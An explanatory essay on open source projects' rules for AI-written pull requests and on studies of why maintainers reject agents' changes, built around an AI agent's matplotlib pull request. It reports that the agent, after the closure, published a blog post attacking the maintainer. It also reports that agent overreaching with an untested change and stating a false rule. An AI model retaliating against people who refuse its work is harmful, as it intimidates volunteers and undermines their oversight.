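# What open source maintainers' rules on AI contributions show about machine judgment

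## What does a maintainer decide, and what would show an agent's judgment?

Anyone may read, copy and change the code of open source software, and many projects accept changes from strangers. Someone who finds a bug can edit a copy of the code and ask the project to adopt the edit. On GitHub, the largest site hosting such projects, this request is called a pull request (PR). The project's maintainers, who are often volunteers, have the authority to refuse the pull request or merge it, which means accepting it into the project's code.

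Since 2025, many pull requests have come from coding agents, which are AI systems that read a codebase, edit it, run commands and can open pull requests. Maintainers have responded with written rules. Hora, Robbes and Zacchiroli (2026), in *We Permit the Use of AI, but [...]*, collected 281 such policies, most of which allow AI on conditions. Maintainers have also refused many AI-written changes, sometimes giving reasons. These rules and refusals are evidence about whether an agent can tell which change a project wants, how far the change should go and how confident to be in it. Automated coding tests mostly don't measure this judgment. The quality of the evidence depends on what maintainers are deciding when they accept or refuse a change, and on how far they react to the code rather than to the fact that an AI wrote it.

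### One pull request, from issue to verdict

In February 2026, issue 31130 was open on matplotlib, a Python plotting library. An issue is a public note of a bug or a wanted improvement, and this one proposed replacing column_stack, a function from the numerical library NumPy, with a faster equivalent. It had the label "Good first issue", which marks tasks suitable for newcomers. Willison (2026), a programmer who blogs about AI, described the potential gain as minor.

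An AI agent operating under the name MJ Rathbun took it up. *First Open Source Contribution* (Rathbun, 2026) reports that the agent wrote a script to replace all 52 uses of column_stack across 20 files with vstack, then opened pull request 31132. Continuous integration (CI), the automated builds and tests that run on each proposed change, failed almost at once. The two functions agree only for inputs of certain shapes. Given a table of 19 rows and 3 columns and a plain list of 19 numbers, column_stack adds the list to the table as a fourth column. But vstack treats the list as a row of 19 numbers, which cannot be stacked under rows of 3. The agent cut the change back to 9 replacements in 4 files, and CI passed.

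The next step is review, for which Matplotlib's *Pull request guidelines* give a checklist. Its first item is "Is the feature / bugfix reasonable?" Coding conventions and documentation follow, and passing the tests appears further down, as a matter of workflow. A change to the library's code needs approval from two core developers, to keep the project's direction consistent and to catch accidents. A change with one approval can still be merged if a core developer champions it and nobody asks for a second review within a week. Whoever gives the last required approval normally merges the change.

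Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer maintainer of matplotlib, closed pull request 31132, which an AI agent had submitted. Shambaugh explains in *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* that the project required a human in the loop who could demonstrate an understanding of any new code, so closing the request was routine. The agent then published a blog post accusing Shambaugh of prejudice, which made the case famous, and later apologised.

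### What the tests leave out

Tests catch the failures that somebody thought to test for. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, had four active maintainers from three projects review AI-written patches without knowing who or what had written them (*Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main*, 2026). The maintainers would have refused roughly half of the patches that had passed a benchmark's automated tests, even after METR adjusted for noise in their verdicts. Some patches did not fix the problem, some broke other code, and some were poorly written. The agents dated from mid-2024 to late 2025 and had one attempt with no feedback, so the result is better evidence of a gap between testing and review than of what agents can do now.

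Those reviewers were looking at code for problems their projects had already decided to fix. In ordinary review, a maintainer must also decide whether the project wants the change. Replying to the pull request for a faster function call, Shambaugh listed runtime performance as one goal among several, alongside review burden, trust and the health of the community. Matplotlib's *Contributing guide* now reserves good first issues for newcomers, in the hope that they will keep contributing, and warns that maintainers will close AI-generated pull requests for those issues. By that reasoning, keeping the issue open for a newcomer mattered more to matplotlib than having an agent fix it.

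A maintainer also decides whether the change suits the surrounding code and whether people can maintain it afterwards. Matplotlib discourages purely stylistic edits because they obscure the record of functional changes. The column_stack edit had a functional purpose, but like those edits, it had a small drawback for maintenance. It replaces one call that has a descriptive name with a stack followed by a transpose, and the next person to edit that line has to know which array shapes make the replacement safe.

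That next person may well be a maintainer, since the contributor may have gone. *OSS code review, in the era of LLMs* (ezyang, 2026) contrasts reviewing a teammate, with whom the reviewer builds a shared understanding over time, with reviewing a drive-by contributor, when it is unclear whether a long-term relationship is worth the effort. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (Agarwal, Miller and colleagues, 2026) lists knowledge transfer, onboarding, team awareness and governance as purposes of review besides catching defects. A maintainer who explains NumPy array shapes to a student may gain a colleague, but it is much less clear what the project gains from explaining them to an unsupervised agent.

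### The five decisions that make up judgment

Judgment is distinct from skill at writing code and covers five decisions: whether to act, what the real problem is, how much to change, how sure to be, and what to tell the reviewer. An agent can get one right and another badly wrong. The matplotlib pull request involved all five.

The agent first had to decide whether to act, and it treated an open issue as an open invitation. Shambaugh replied that the contributing guide or the comments on the issue would have shown otherwise. Even good code makes work for maintainers. *Respectful Open Source* (Nesbitt, 2026) endorses a remark that a contribution, however carefully worded, "still lands as a thing that needs a decision", and describes leaving a fix on a personal copy of the code instead of sending it in, which the agent could also have done. People misjudge this too. *Stay away from my trash*,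 a post from the drawing software company tldraw, recalls its author's early pull request to another project, Excalidraw. The maintainers closed it because they wanted an issue first, and the author stayed and caught up on the history.

The title of issue 31130 names a substitution, but the purpose is to make plotting faster, and that depends on which calls run often enough to matter. *Two Hours of War* (Rathbun, 2026) reports a drop from 20.63 to 13.18 microseconds, or 36%. This saves about seven millionths of a second, and a maintainer cannot tell from that figure alone whether any plot draws noticeably sooner. The issue's label also pointed to a shortage of easy tasks for beginners, which the patch would have made slightly worse.

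The agent first tried to change everything, making 52 replacements. It then cut the number to 9, and in its account the next day it mentions only three safe locations, in three files. The smaller change was plainly better, and the agent itself concluded that incremental changes are safer. But it cut back because CI had failed. A small first attempt, before any test had failed, would have been better evidence of judgment.

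The agent was also overconfident, and it admitted that it should have tested locally before submitting. The same post contains a less obvious error. It lists three rules for replacing column_stack safely, and the second, which covers two tables, is false. With two tables of 19 rows and 3 columns each, column_stack returns 19 rows and 6 columns, while the recommended replacement returns 3 rows and 38 columns. CI could still pass if none of the remaining edits relied on that rule, so a passing run was weak support for the general lesson the agent stated without hedging.

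Finally, an agent has to decide what to tell the reviewer. Matplotlib's current template has questions on why the change is necessary, what problem it solves, why the contributor implemented it this way and whether AI was used. For this change, a reviewer would want to know which array shapes each edit assumes and how the author checked them. A long description may still leave this out. Lamb (2026), in *My plan for reviewing PRs in Open Source Projects*, complains of lengthy descriptions that detail the code but give little context about the problem. The agent also has to decide how to respond to the verdict. Shambaugh suggested in reply that a contributor who disagreed should begin by asking for an explanation, whereas the agent began with a public attack.

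### Whose judgment the verdict measures

An AI-assisted contribution is a change written partly or wholly with AI that a person submits and takes responsibility for. An autonomous contribution is one that an agent chooses, writes and submits without a person reviewing it. The difference affects what a refusal can show. Suppose a student had asked a model to fix issue 31130 and submitted the 52 replacements. The model would have proposed too broad a change, but the student would have picked the issue, skipped the tests and passed the result on, so the maintainer would have been judging them both.

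An autonomous contribution comes closer to testing the agent alone, though somebody still deployed the agent and may have written its instructions. Outsiders often cannot tell how much that person did. Shambaugh thought it more than likely that no human had told the agent to write its attack, but could not identify who was running it.

Researchers' labels also do not establish whether an agent exercises judgment. *Security in the Age of AI Teammates* notes that GitHub's Copilot agent works on issues that maintainers assign to it, whereas the agent Devin can explore a codebase and choose tasks itself.

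With Copilot, a person usually decides whether to act before the agent writes any code. Labelling a pull request "agent-authored" may show who wrote the code but not who decided it should be written.

### The lost signal of effort

Maintainers could once treat a stranger's pull request as a rough sign that the person was serious. According to the analyst firm RedMonk, writing code took time and understanding a codebase took effort, so the work of contributing mostly filtered out people who were not serious. A plausible patch implied that its author had spent some hours with the code and could probably discuss it. Hora and colleagues identify a related assumption in open source, that a contributor's own effort will justify the scarce attention of reviewers.

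Agents have weakened both inferences. A person can now generate a pull request in seconds, but GitHub's *Welcome to the Eternal September of open source* (2026) says, "The cost to create has dropped but the cost to review has not." Lamb, who helps maintain the data-processing project Apache DataFusion, has seen contributors submit more than ten pull requests in a day, and often gets what look like unedited AI replies to review comments within minutes. The tldraw post goes further and asks why a maintainer would want someone else to write the code if writing it is the easy part.

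Lamb now looks for other signs of commitment, giving priority to pull requests from people who use the software, earlier contributors and established GitHub accounts, and to those that other contributors have already approved. This seems a sensible way to ration time, though Lamb concedes that it creates a chicken-and-egg problem for newcomers. It also makes the outcome harder to interpret, because a sound patch from an unknown account may wait for weeks or lapse for reasons unrelated to the patch.

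### Three kinds of evidence

Policy texts show what maintainers demand and fear, but not how often agents go wrong or how strictly anyone enforces the rules. A stated reason for rejection can link a patch to a specific fault, but only where a maintainer wrote one down, and it may be incomplete. Merge outcomes cover far more cases, but they show only whether a patch was accepted, which depends on the quality of the code and everything else a maintainer weighs. Pull request 31132 would count as a failure in such data, although Shambaugh closed it under a rule about who may contribute.

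Much of the research on merge outcomes draws on AIDev, a public dataset of pull requests opened by coding agents on GitHub. *AIDev* (Li, Zhang and Hassan, 2026) describes 932,791 pull requests from 116,211 repositories and five agents: OpenAI Codex, Devin, GitHub Copilot, Cursor and Claude Code. A curated subset of 33,596, from 2,807 repositories with more than 100 stars (GitHub's bookmarks, a rough measure of popularity), also includes review comments, code changes and linked issues. Studies quote different totals partly because an earlier version of the dataset, introduced in *The Rise of AI Teammates in Software Engineering (SE) 3.0* (2025), held 456,535 pull requests.

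Agents' work in the dataset is identified by bot accounts, labels and commit metadata, according to *Security in the Age of AI Teammates* (2026), so the dataset can miss a person who pastes in a model's code and leaves no trace. Codex accounts for 21,799 pull requests in the curated subset and Claude Code for only 459, so an overall average mostly describes Codex. Collection stopped on August 1, 2025. *CodeHealth Predicts the Token Cost of Agentic Code Review* (October 2026) still used samples from the dataset, when the agents in it were more than a year old.

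Newer data would still be hard to interpret. Agarwal and colleagues used a different collection of agents' pull requests to test whether these get less independent review than human ones. They found a higher rate of independent review than for human pull requests when they counted the developer who invoked the agent as an independent reviewer, and a lower rate when they counted that developer as the author.

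## What do the policies forbid, allow and demand?

Most projects with written rules on AI accept AI-written code if a person has checked it and takes responsibility for it. The fullest figures come from a study Hora and colleagues published in September 2026. They searched the 2,000 most-starred active GitHub repositories for rules on AI in dedicated policy files, general contribution guidelines, and the configuration files that instruct coding agents. After reading the candidates to discard false hits, they had policies from 245 repositories. They added 36 from well-known projects and organisations, such as the Linux kernel and the Apache Software Foundation, for a total of 281.

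The search found no policy for roughly seven in eight of the popular repositories. The three researchers divided the 281 policies among themselves and classified each on six points. As a check, two of them separately classified the same 30 policies and agreed on 90% of the points.

They found that 83.3% of the policies allow AI in code contributions, including 7.1% that encourage it, and 14.9% forbid it. Most (67.3%) require a high level of human involvement, which usually means that the contributor must review, understand or test the work. Nearly half (48.8%) require contributors to disclose AI use, while 4.6% explicitly do not. The contributor is accountable for the result under 43.4% of the policies, and none waives accountability.

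Maintainers are stricter about AI-written messages than about AI-written code. Of all the policies, 27.8% forbid AI in comments, discussions and other communication. Most policies don't cover communication. Among the 119 that do, 78 (about two-thirds) forbid AI, compared with 42 (15%) of the 276 that cover code. DuckDB, a database project, tells people to write their own comments, and its maintainers may hide any they believe an AI wrote.

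Disclosure rules vary widely. Most that specify a place call for the statement in the pull request description, and others call for it in the commit message, the note that accompanies each recorded change. RustPython asks for an "Assisted-by" line naming the agent and model, and forbids the "Co-authored-by" line that coding agents often add by default. Apache Kafka accepts "Co-authored-by". Requests, a Python library, makes contributors remove AI co-author tags. A commit that satisfies Kafka can therefore break the rules of the other two, and researchers who rely on these traces will find AI work more easily in some projects than in others.

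### How maintainers enforce the rules

In many policies, maintainers also warn how they will respond to AI slop, their term for low-value AI-generated contributions that take more effort to review than to produce. Hora and colleagues counted 188 countermeasures of ten kinds.

| Countermeasure | Times found | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Close the pull request with little or no review | 91 | rqlite may close apparent slop without comment |
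| Ban or block the user | 39 | Oxc bans people who repeatedly submit slop |
| Disallow autonomous agents | 26 | Zed accepts nothing from them |
| Restrict new or outside contributors | 9 | Mypy closes newcomers' mostly AI-generated pull requests |
| Require approval before submission | 6 | Docusaurus wants significant changes agreed in an issue first |
| Add instructions for agents | 4 | llama.cpp tells autonomous agents to stop |
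| Label the pull request | 4 | Vitest marks suspected cases "maybe automated" |
| Limit the number of pull requests | 3 | Kilo Code allows three at a time |
| Stop accepting pull requests | 3 | PocketBase has temporarily closed them to outsiders |
| Denounce the user | 3 | Ghostty keeps a public list |

Closing a pull request unread saves time because nobody has to judge the code, but a sound patch could be rejected along with the bad ones if its description sounds machine-written. Apache Flink's policy is more informative because it lists the signs that lead its maintainers to close a request: long blocks of unreviewed prose, scaffolding that does nothing, tests that don't exercise the change and padded commit messages. These are faults in the work itself, whether a person or a machine produced it.

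At most 26 of the 281 policies (about 9%) explicitly ban autonomous agents. Far more projects exclude them in practice, because an agent that submits work without human review also breaks the 189 policies that require high human involvement. Vitest's maintainers allow for mistaken suspicion by giving a real person three days to respond before they close a labelled request.

Enforcement depends heavily on contributors being honest about their use of AI. *AI slop is piling up highest on the biggest open-source projects* (Zorz, 2026) reports a Linux Foundation survey in which about one in five contributors who use AI never mention it, and about a quarter of projects have no way to check AI-assisted work.

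### Why the surveys give different figures

Other surveys put the share of bans anywhere from 10% to 22%, mainly because they count different things.

*To Ban or not to Ban?* (Yang, He and Zhou, 2026) examines the AI contribution rules that 67 projects and communities had in force in February 2026. The researchers judged that 14 projects or communities (20.9%) mainly prohibit AI contributions, 40 admit them under special conditions such as disclosure, and 13 mostly apply their ordinary quality standards whatever tool the contributor used. They found 37 of the cases by screening the 800 most-starred repositories and the other 30 by following links from those. Following links favours policies that other projects cite, which are likely to include well-known bans. The researchers say they were not trying to estimate how common each kind of policy is.

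Their categories are also approximate, because they classified each project by its dominant approach and 23 of the 67 mixed approaches. Of the 40 projects that allow AI under conditions, 43% still ban some contributions outright, such as fully generated pull requests or unverified security reports.

*AI Policy, Disclosure, and Human in the Loop* (Hora and Robbes, 2026), an earlier study of 118 policies, found that 78% allowed AI and 22% discouraged it. Hora and colleagues compare that 78% with their own 83.3% and see no sign of a move towards restriction. The comparison is weak because both the sample and the category changed between the two studies. The earlier study put Mastodon, a social network, among the 22% because its policy said "We generally do not encourage AI-assisted contributions", which falls well short of forbidding them.

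The Linux Foundation's *Navigating Open Source Software Development in the Generative AI Era* (2026) surveyed people about their projects instead of reading policies. According to Rudra's *Red Hat Funded a Report* (2026), 119 people answered the policy question. Of these, 35% said that their project formally permitted AI, 10% that it banned AI, 23% that it planned to write a policy and 32% that it had neither a policy nor a plan for one. The Foundation's summary says that only one in three projects has a formal policy, but this seems to leave out the bans, which would bring the figure to 45%.

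| Survey | What it counted | Share against AI |
|---|---|---|
| Hora and colleagues | 281 policies | 14.9% forbid it in code |
| Hora and Robbes | 118 policies | 22% discourage it |
| Yang and colleagues | 67 projects and communities with rules | 20.9% mainly prohibit it |
| Linux Foundation | 119 answers, including projects without rules | 10% ban it |

Leaving projects without a policy out of the Linux Foundation's figures raises the share with bans to 22%, close to the share in the two smaller studies. The match may be luck, because 10% of 119 respondents is about 12 people, and the Foundation recruited them through its own newsletters and social channels and those of partners such as Red Hat. Bans look rare if repositories without policies are counted in the study by Hora and colleagues. Even if all 42 bans on AI code came from the 2,000 popular repositories, only about 2% of those repositories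 would have one.

RedMonk's *The Generative AI Policy Landscape in Open Source* is a hand-built collection of policies that grew through readers' suggestions, and a later version covers 86 organisations. It counts a foundation such as Apache, whose policy governs many projects, the same as a single project, so it is a poor basis for estimating a ban rate. It is more useful for studying motives, because it records whether each organisation raised concerns about quality, copyright or ethics.

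### Individual policies, from strict to welcoming

The programming language Zig has one of the strictest policies, accepting no text from a large language model (LLM), "whether it be code or prose". Open Source Says No, a website that catalogues bans, recorded the ban on AI-written patches as still in force in October 2026. Zig's maintainers had complained that GitHub's Copilot turned a simple bug explanation into a long monologue containing false information. Yang and colleagues report that the maintainers expected fewer violations after moving the project from GitHub to another host, Codeberg, because GitHub had been promoting AI tools aggressively.

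QEMU, which emulates one computer on another, declines contributions that its maintainers believe include or derive from AI-generated content. That wording was the same in February and October 2026. NetBSD, an operating system, presumes LLM-generated code to be "tainted" but lets developers commit it with prior written approval from the project's core team.

The llama.cpp project allows AI "solely in an assistive capacity" and requires disclosure. By August 2026, its contribution guide also included instructions for autonomous agents to stop and to remove the project from their list of targets. The project makes software for running language models, so its restrictions are unlikely to stem from hostility to AI.

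Ghostty, a terminal program, accepts AI-assisted code if contributors disclose which tool they used and how much of the work it did. Contributors must also be able to explain, without AI, what the change does and how it interacts with the rest of the system. Ghostty puts people who submit bad AI work on a public denouncement list and blocks their future contributions. Other projects may use the list too.

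The Linux kernel permits AI and asks contributors to credit it with an "Assisted-by" line. Zorz wrote in October 2026 that the line names the tool and the model, but Hora and colleagues report that the kernel had recently dropped the requirement to name models, to "avoid free advertising to proprietary software companies". Hora and colleagues are probably right, since they quote the reason for the change. LLVM, a compiler project, also allows AI-generated code with conditions, and its community has argued publicly about how the policy fits its code of conduct and everyday practice.

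PicoClaw was built largely with AI and encourages contributors to use it. They must state whether the work is fully AI-generated, mostly AI-generated or mostly human-written, and they remain responsible for it. Plate goes further, calling AI pull requests "first-class citizens" and giving agents directions for replying to automated reviewers. The ClickHouse database project doesn't require disclosure because it considers AI a normal tool, like a keyboard.

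These policies are changing quickly. Of 92 dedicated policy files that Hora and colleagues tracked, 84 dated from 2026, and maintainers had already revised about half. Some revisions reverse the earlier rule. Meilisearch, a search engine, required disclosure of AI use in the text the researchers collected, but by 11 November 2026 Open Source Says No recorded a ban on AI-generated content in "external contributions", including comments. As worded, the ban applies only to outsiders, which suggests that the maintainers' main concern is what strangers send them. NetBox, a network-management tool, lifted its prohibition and added guidance for coding agents.

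### Would the rules still exclude a perfectly competent agent?

Suppose an agent got all five judgment decisions right, from whether to act to what to tell the reviewer. If a maintainer's reason for a rule would exclude even this agent, that reason is not evidence that today's agents have poor judgment. Concerns about copyright, ethics, training newcomers and accountability would all still exclude it, at least when it worked alone. Concerns about code quality would not, and concerns about reviewer time would only partly apply.

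This test has to apply to the reason for a ban, because a flat ban excludes every agent whatever the motive behind it. Maintainers also can't recognise a perfect agent before reviewing its work, so they might reasonably keep a ban based on quality for some time after quality improved.

QEMU's stated concern is that the copyright and licence status of AI output is "ill-defined", a legal problem that programming skill can't resolve. The Linux Foundation's *Guidance Regarding Use of Generative AI Tools for Open Source Software Development* treats the risk as manageable. It lets contributors submit AI output if the tool's terms are compatible with the project's licence and they have permission for any third-party material in it. A careful agent could help contributors meet these conditions by noticing when it had reproduced someone else's code, but QEMU's blanket rule makes no allowance for that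 ability.

Ethical objections don't depend on agents' performance either. The file server copyparty advertises itself as "100% organic, free-range, human-written software", a description that AI-written code can't meet however good it is. Mastodon's policy discouraged AI to reinforce human interaction. RedMonk finds that quality and philosophical concerns increasingly motivate bans, alongside technical risk. If a project has several such reasons, better agents might remove one and leave the ban in place.

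Matplotlib reserves easy tasks for newcomers. This kind of rule would exclude a perfect agent more clearly than any other, because a better agent would use up the easy tasks faster. Hora and colleagues found two policy revisions that prohibited AI on issues that were labelled as easy and came with instructions. The need for such tasks may be growing. Zorz reports that in the Linux Foundation survey, more maintainers said new contributors now needed extra mentoring than said they needed less.

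Accountability depends largely on whether a person is involved. CloudNativePG, a database tool, holds the human contributor solely responsible and never accepts "The AI generated it" as an answer. A perfect agent working alone would fail that rule because no person would be responsible, but someone who used the same agent and took responsibility for the result could pass. The OSRF, a robotics foundation, similarly allows AI if contributors understand the tools' limits, verify the output and disclose that they used AI.

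Complaints about reviewer time are of two kinds. One is that bad submissions waste it, and a perfect agent would not submit any. Rudra reports an estimate that 25% of incoming pull requests are slop, based on the impressions of 111 survey respondents rather than a count. The other complaint is that there are too many submissions, and good ones add to the volume too. Even an agent that checked the queue before submitting could not prevent hundreds of others from submitting at the same moment. The Jaeger monitoring project limits how many pull requests new contributors may have open at once, which makes sense however good the patches are.

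The size of a change also matters. Yang and colleagues describe a 19,000-line pull request, generated with Claude Code, to Node.js, a widely used system for running JavaScript. In response, more than 80 developers petitioned for a ban on AI-assisted contributions. The submitter sat on the project's technical steering committee, so the protest can't be explained by a newcomer's carelessness.

Complaints about code quality bear on agents' judgment. PyTorch, a machine-learning library, encourages AI use but warns that current LLMs, if not properly guided, easily produce "seemingly correct PRs or issues with major flaws". This warning is unusually direct evidence because it describes the models' output and not just the contributor's duties. The security project Metasploit complained of work that looked neat but "did nothing it said it did". Immich, a photo manager, asks people not to submit LLM-generated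 pull requests because they tend to need a lot of back-and-forth.

Some quality arguments rest on weaker evidence. Creative Commons' *Avoiding generative AI development tools* (2025) announced a ban "until further notice", partly because the organisation saw no benefit from the tools. It cited findings that developers took 19% longer with AI and that 95% of organisations got no return from generative AI. Neither figure measures the quality of the resulting contributions, and both date from 2025. Better tools could in principle remove this reason for the ban, since it depends on an evaluation of current tools.

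Complaints about the quality of AI contributions can quickly become outdated, as happened at curl, a data-transfer tool. According to Zorz, curl's lead developer, Daniel Stenberg, said in 2025 that AI slop in security reports was overwhelming the project. By April 2026, Stenberg said that the slop had stopped and that curl was receiving a growing number of very good reports, almost all made with AI's help. Better AI may explain only part of the improvement, because curl had also stopped paying rewards for reports, which removed an incentive to invent problems.

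### Does "understand what you submit" imply a defect in agents?

The most common condition in the policies is that a person must understand AI-assisted work, or at least review or test it. One reading is that maintainers don't yet trust agents enough to do without this condition. Nobody asks contributors to read the machine code that a compiler produces, because people trust compilers. If maintainers trusted agents as much, they would have less reason to insist that contributors check every line. A few projects already ask for less. Gemini Voyager, for example, tells contributors that they need not fully understand every line an agent generates.

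The requirement to understand the code applies to the people who contribute it. Docusaurus, a tool for building documentation sites, requires contributors to be able to explain every line, whether they or an AI wrote it. Curl's quality and licensing obligations also apply whether or not a contributor used AI. Once maintainers could no longer tell from a patch that its contributor understood the code, they might well spell the requirement out, even if agents made no more mistakes than people.

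The reply explains most of the wording better, but part of the first argument still stands. Human understanding serves at least two purposes. It helps catch errors before submission, and it gives the project someone who can discuss the change and repair it later. A perfect agent would make the first purpose unnecessary, but maintainers might still want the second. The maintainers of uv, a Python package manager, require a human who understands the work because of the "foundational nature" of their projects. This shows that they are concerned about how much harm a mistake could do, but not how often they expect agents to make one.

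A rule that separated the two jobs would be more revealing. Kornia, a computer-vision library, requires contributors to include local test logs in every pull request that changes how the software works, and to cite an existing library as a reference. These demands address errors directly. If projects began to accept such evidence in place of human understanding, that would suggest errors had been the main worry. For now, the demand to understand is weak evidence of a defect in agents, and PyTorch's description of what models get wrong is much stronger evidence.

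### Obeying the rules takes judgment too

A rule that has nothing to do with competence can still test an agent that can read it. An autonomous agent that opens a pull request on llama.cpp after reading the instruction to stop has misjudged whether to act, even if its patch is good. DSPy, a library for building AI programs, gives agents the alternative of telling their users to submit the contribution personally. JabRef, a reference manager, instructs agents not to write entire pull requests or automate their submission.

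An agent may also have to choose between these instructions and its user's. A user who tells it to submit a patch may not know that the project forbids this, and an agent with good judgment would mention the rule before submitting. But Yang and colleagues caution that the effect of such instructions depends on whether tools read and follow them. A rejection for breaking a policy is therefore better evidence of poor judgment if the agent had seen the rule than if it hadn't.

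## How often do maintainers say why they rejected an AI-written change?

Maintainers often reject an AI-written change without saying why. In five studies of pull requests traced to coding agents, researchers read the rejections one by one and found no reason for 33% to 69% of them, depending on the study. Some of the others were rejected because someone else had done the work, the discussion had lapsed or the project bans AI. A fault in the change itself was the reason given for only 6% to 36% of all rejections. All five studies count a pull request as rejected if anyone closed it without merging it, whether or not that person was a maintainer.

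### How researchers chose the rejections

Four of the studies sampled AIDev's curated subset of popular projects. The agents' pull requests in that subset date from December 2024 to July 2025, according to *Code Change Characteristics and Description Alignment* (2026). *The Rise of AI Teammates in Software Engineering (SE) 3.0* gives 16 May 2025 as the start date for collecting Codex's pull requests, so the four studies cover Codex in its first weeks. Because they share a source, agreement between them is weaker evidence than agreement between independent samples would be.

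*Where Do AI Coding Agents Fail?* (Ehsani, Al Mujahid and colleagues, 2026) sampled 600 rejected pull requests across the five agents and gave each a primary reason for rejection. Thirty-eight were no longer accessible, which left 562, but the paper's percentages are still out of 600. *Why Agentic-PRs Get Rejected* (Nakashima, Ishimoto and colleagues, 2026) sampled 654 rejections, 109 from each agent and 109 from human contributors. The human sample allows a comparison of how maintainers treat agents' work and people's.

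Peralta, Hoshi and colleagues inspected 717 closed pull requests, 353 of them rejected, from projects with at least 500 stars (*Why Are Agentic Pull Requests Merged or Rejected?*, 2026). They judged whether each rejection was due to a failure by the agent, had another cause or had no cause they could identify. Abujadallah, Arabat and Sayagh read 306 rejected bug fixes (*Understanding the Rejection of Fixes Generated by Agentic Pull Requests*, 2026). They chose bug fixes because they expected the reasons for rejecting them to be technical more often than matters of preference. They excluded Codex because the label alone didn't show how much Codex had contributed.

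In *Merged, Not Measured*, Qi, Li and colleagues (2026) read 480 rejected changes meant to make software faster. They used a later version of AIDev that runs to 24 October 2025 and adds Google's agent Jules.

A sixth study selected pull requests by maintainers' complaints instead of traces left by agents. Raskin, Devroey and Vanderose (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Maintainer-Identified AI Slop Pull Requests*, searched 10,000 popular repositories for pull requests with terms such as "slop" or "ai spam" in the title or a label, because maintainers often rename or label submissions they regard as slop. After removing 173 false matches, they had 1,786 pull requests from 76 repositories. Maintainers had merged 11 of those pull requests. The oldest dates from July 2024, but 56% date from May to July 2026, so this study covers much newer agents than the others, though it doesn't identify which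 ones. Only 14% of the contributors disclosed AI use at the outset, and some of the rest may have written the code themselves.

| Study | Pull requests read | Period | No reason found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ehsani and colleagues | 562 from five agents | Dec 2024 to July 2025 | 228 (41%) |
| Nakashima and colleagues | 545 from five agents | Dec 2024 to July 2025 | 376 (69%) |
| Nakashima and colleagues | 109 from people | Jan to June 2025 | 68 (62%) |
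| Peralta and colleagues | 353 from five agents | Dec 2024 to July 2025 | 117 (33%) |
| Abujadallah and colleagues | 306 bug fixes from four agents | Dec 2024 to July 2025 | 151 (49%) |
| Qi and colleagues | 480 performance fixes from six agents | up to Oct 2025 | 61% |
| Raskin and colleagues | 1,779 flagged as slop | July 2024 to July 2026 | 439 (25%) |

### People's rejected work also meets silence

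Nakashima and colleagues found no explanation for 69% of the rejected pull requests from agents and 62% of those from humans. With only 109 human cases, the gap could easily be chance. Maintainers often gave humans no reason either, so silence is poor evidence of hostility to AI. *Why Do Pull Requests Go Silent?* (2026) looked at stalled pull requests in general. Of the cases it coded from general review comments, it traced 14.9% to an unresponsive reviewer and only 0.13% to a reviewer explicitly rejecting the change.

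The differences between agents are larger. Nakashima and colleagues found no recorded reason for 83% of rejections of Codex's and Cursor's work and 81% of Copilot's, but only 50% for Devin and Claude Code. Devin's figure is lower partly because it closes its own inactive pull requests and posts a message saying so. These closures account for most of the 32% of its rejections that the researchers attributed to inactivity. In these cases, a researcher can learn from the recorded reason that time ran out, but nothing about the patch.

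Many pull requests from agents get no visible review. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (2026) examined the whole AIDev subset, including merged pull requests. It found no recorded review for 61% and no visible human participation for 84%, though it cautions that a maintainer can read a change without leaving a comment.

Qi and colleagues found that 37% of the rejected performance fixes they studied were closed within a day, without a comment from any person. In one, Copilot had changed 57 lines of a music app called Echo so that it would show saved lyrics first and load fresh ones in the background. Somebody closed the request 17 hours later with no review or comment. The record doesn't show whether the code was wrong, the feature was unwanted or the project didn't want Copilot's help.

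Even a long discussion may not explain the outcome. Peralta and colleagues describe a Copilot pull request to Microsoft's Aspire project that had extensive discussion, several commits and repeated automated tests before it was closed without being merged. They cite it as an example of how little the outcome alone reveals about what shaped the decision.

### Did most of the slop go unexplained?

Raskin and colleagues' table lists no specific reason for 439 (24.7%) of the 1,779 slop pull requests that were still online when the researchers read them. This is the largest single category but not a majority, so when they write that maintainers closed or marked "most" of the pull requests without giving any reason, they probably mean "most common". They are equally imprecise when they attribute "a large majority" of closures to breaches of AI policy or to the contributor's profile, since those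 two reasons cover at most 235 pull requests, or 13%.

Silent rejections are still a minority under a broader definition of silence. Maintainers gave no reason beyond "looks AI to me" in 117 cases, and bots did the same in 54. Counting these cases as silent brings the total to at most 610, or 34%.

However, the table seems to undercount rejections made without a reason. It lists 1,760 reasons for 1,779 pull requests, even though a pull request can have several. The shortfall is concentrated in two repositories, which had 745 flagged pull requests but only 635 recorded reasons, so at least 110 of those pull requests have no entry, not even "unspecified". If they were also rejected without a reason, the share of such rejections would rise to about 30%. For that share to become a majority, about 450 entries would have to be missing, and the paper doesn't mention any missing entries.

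The same two repositories distort the totals in other ways. Transformers, Hugging Face's library of machine-learning models, had 454 flagged pull requests, and click, a Python library for building command-line programs, had 291. Together they supply 42% of the sample and 339 of the 439 unexplained cases. Maintainers there gave no reason for about 46% of flagged pull requests, compared with about 10% in the other 74 repositories. Half of the affected repositories had fewer than five flagged pull requests, and a maintainer can explain a few rejections much more easily than 454.

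The table below gives the maintainers' reasons that do not describe a fault in the change.

| Maintainer's reason | All 76 repositories | Without transformers and click |
|---|---|---|
| None specified | 439 | 100 |
| Breach of the AI policy | 141 | 90 |
| "Looks AI to me" | 117 | 79 |
| Breach of other contribution guidelines | 88 | 87 |
| Author's profile | 82 | 68 |
| Duplicate of an open pull request | 76 | 48 |
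| Author stopped responding | 20 | 16 |
| Issue already fixed | 18 | 7 |
| Issue assigned to someone else or still under discussion | 15 | 4 |
| Misuse of the repository, such as advertising | 13 | 12 |
| Superseded by another pull request | 12 | 8 |
| Opposition to AI on principle | 9 | 6 |
| AI signature in the code or commit | 7 | 5 |

Another 160 reasons came from bots, including 79 breaches of contribution guidelines and 12 judgments on the author's profile. All 12 came from the transformers project, where a bot flags new accounts and accounts that have copied an unusual number of repositories within 24 hours.

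### Reasons that concern the contributor or the queue

Several of the reasons in the slop study depend on who or what the maintainer thinks wrote the code. Breaches of AI policy, "looks AI to me", the author's profile, opposition on principle and AI signatures make up 422 of the 1,760 recorded reasons (24%) when bots are included. A maintainer could give any of these for a flawless patch. The profile rule, for instance, applies to new accounts that open several pull requests in a short time. That may well be a good way to find spam, but a researcher can't use it to judge any particular patch.

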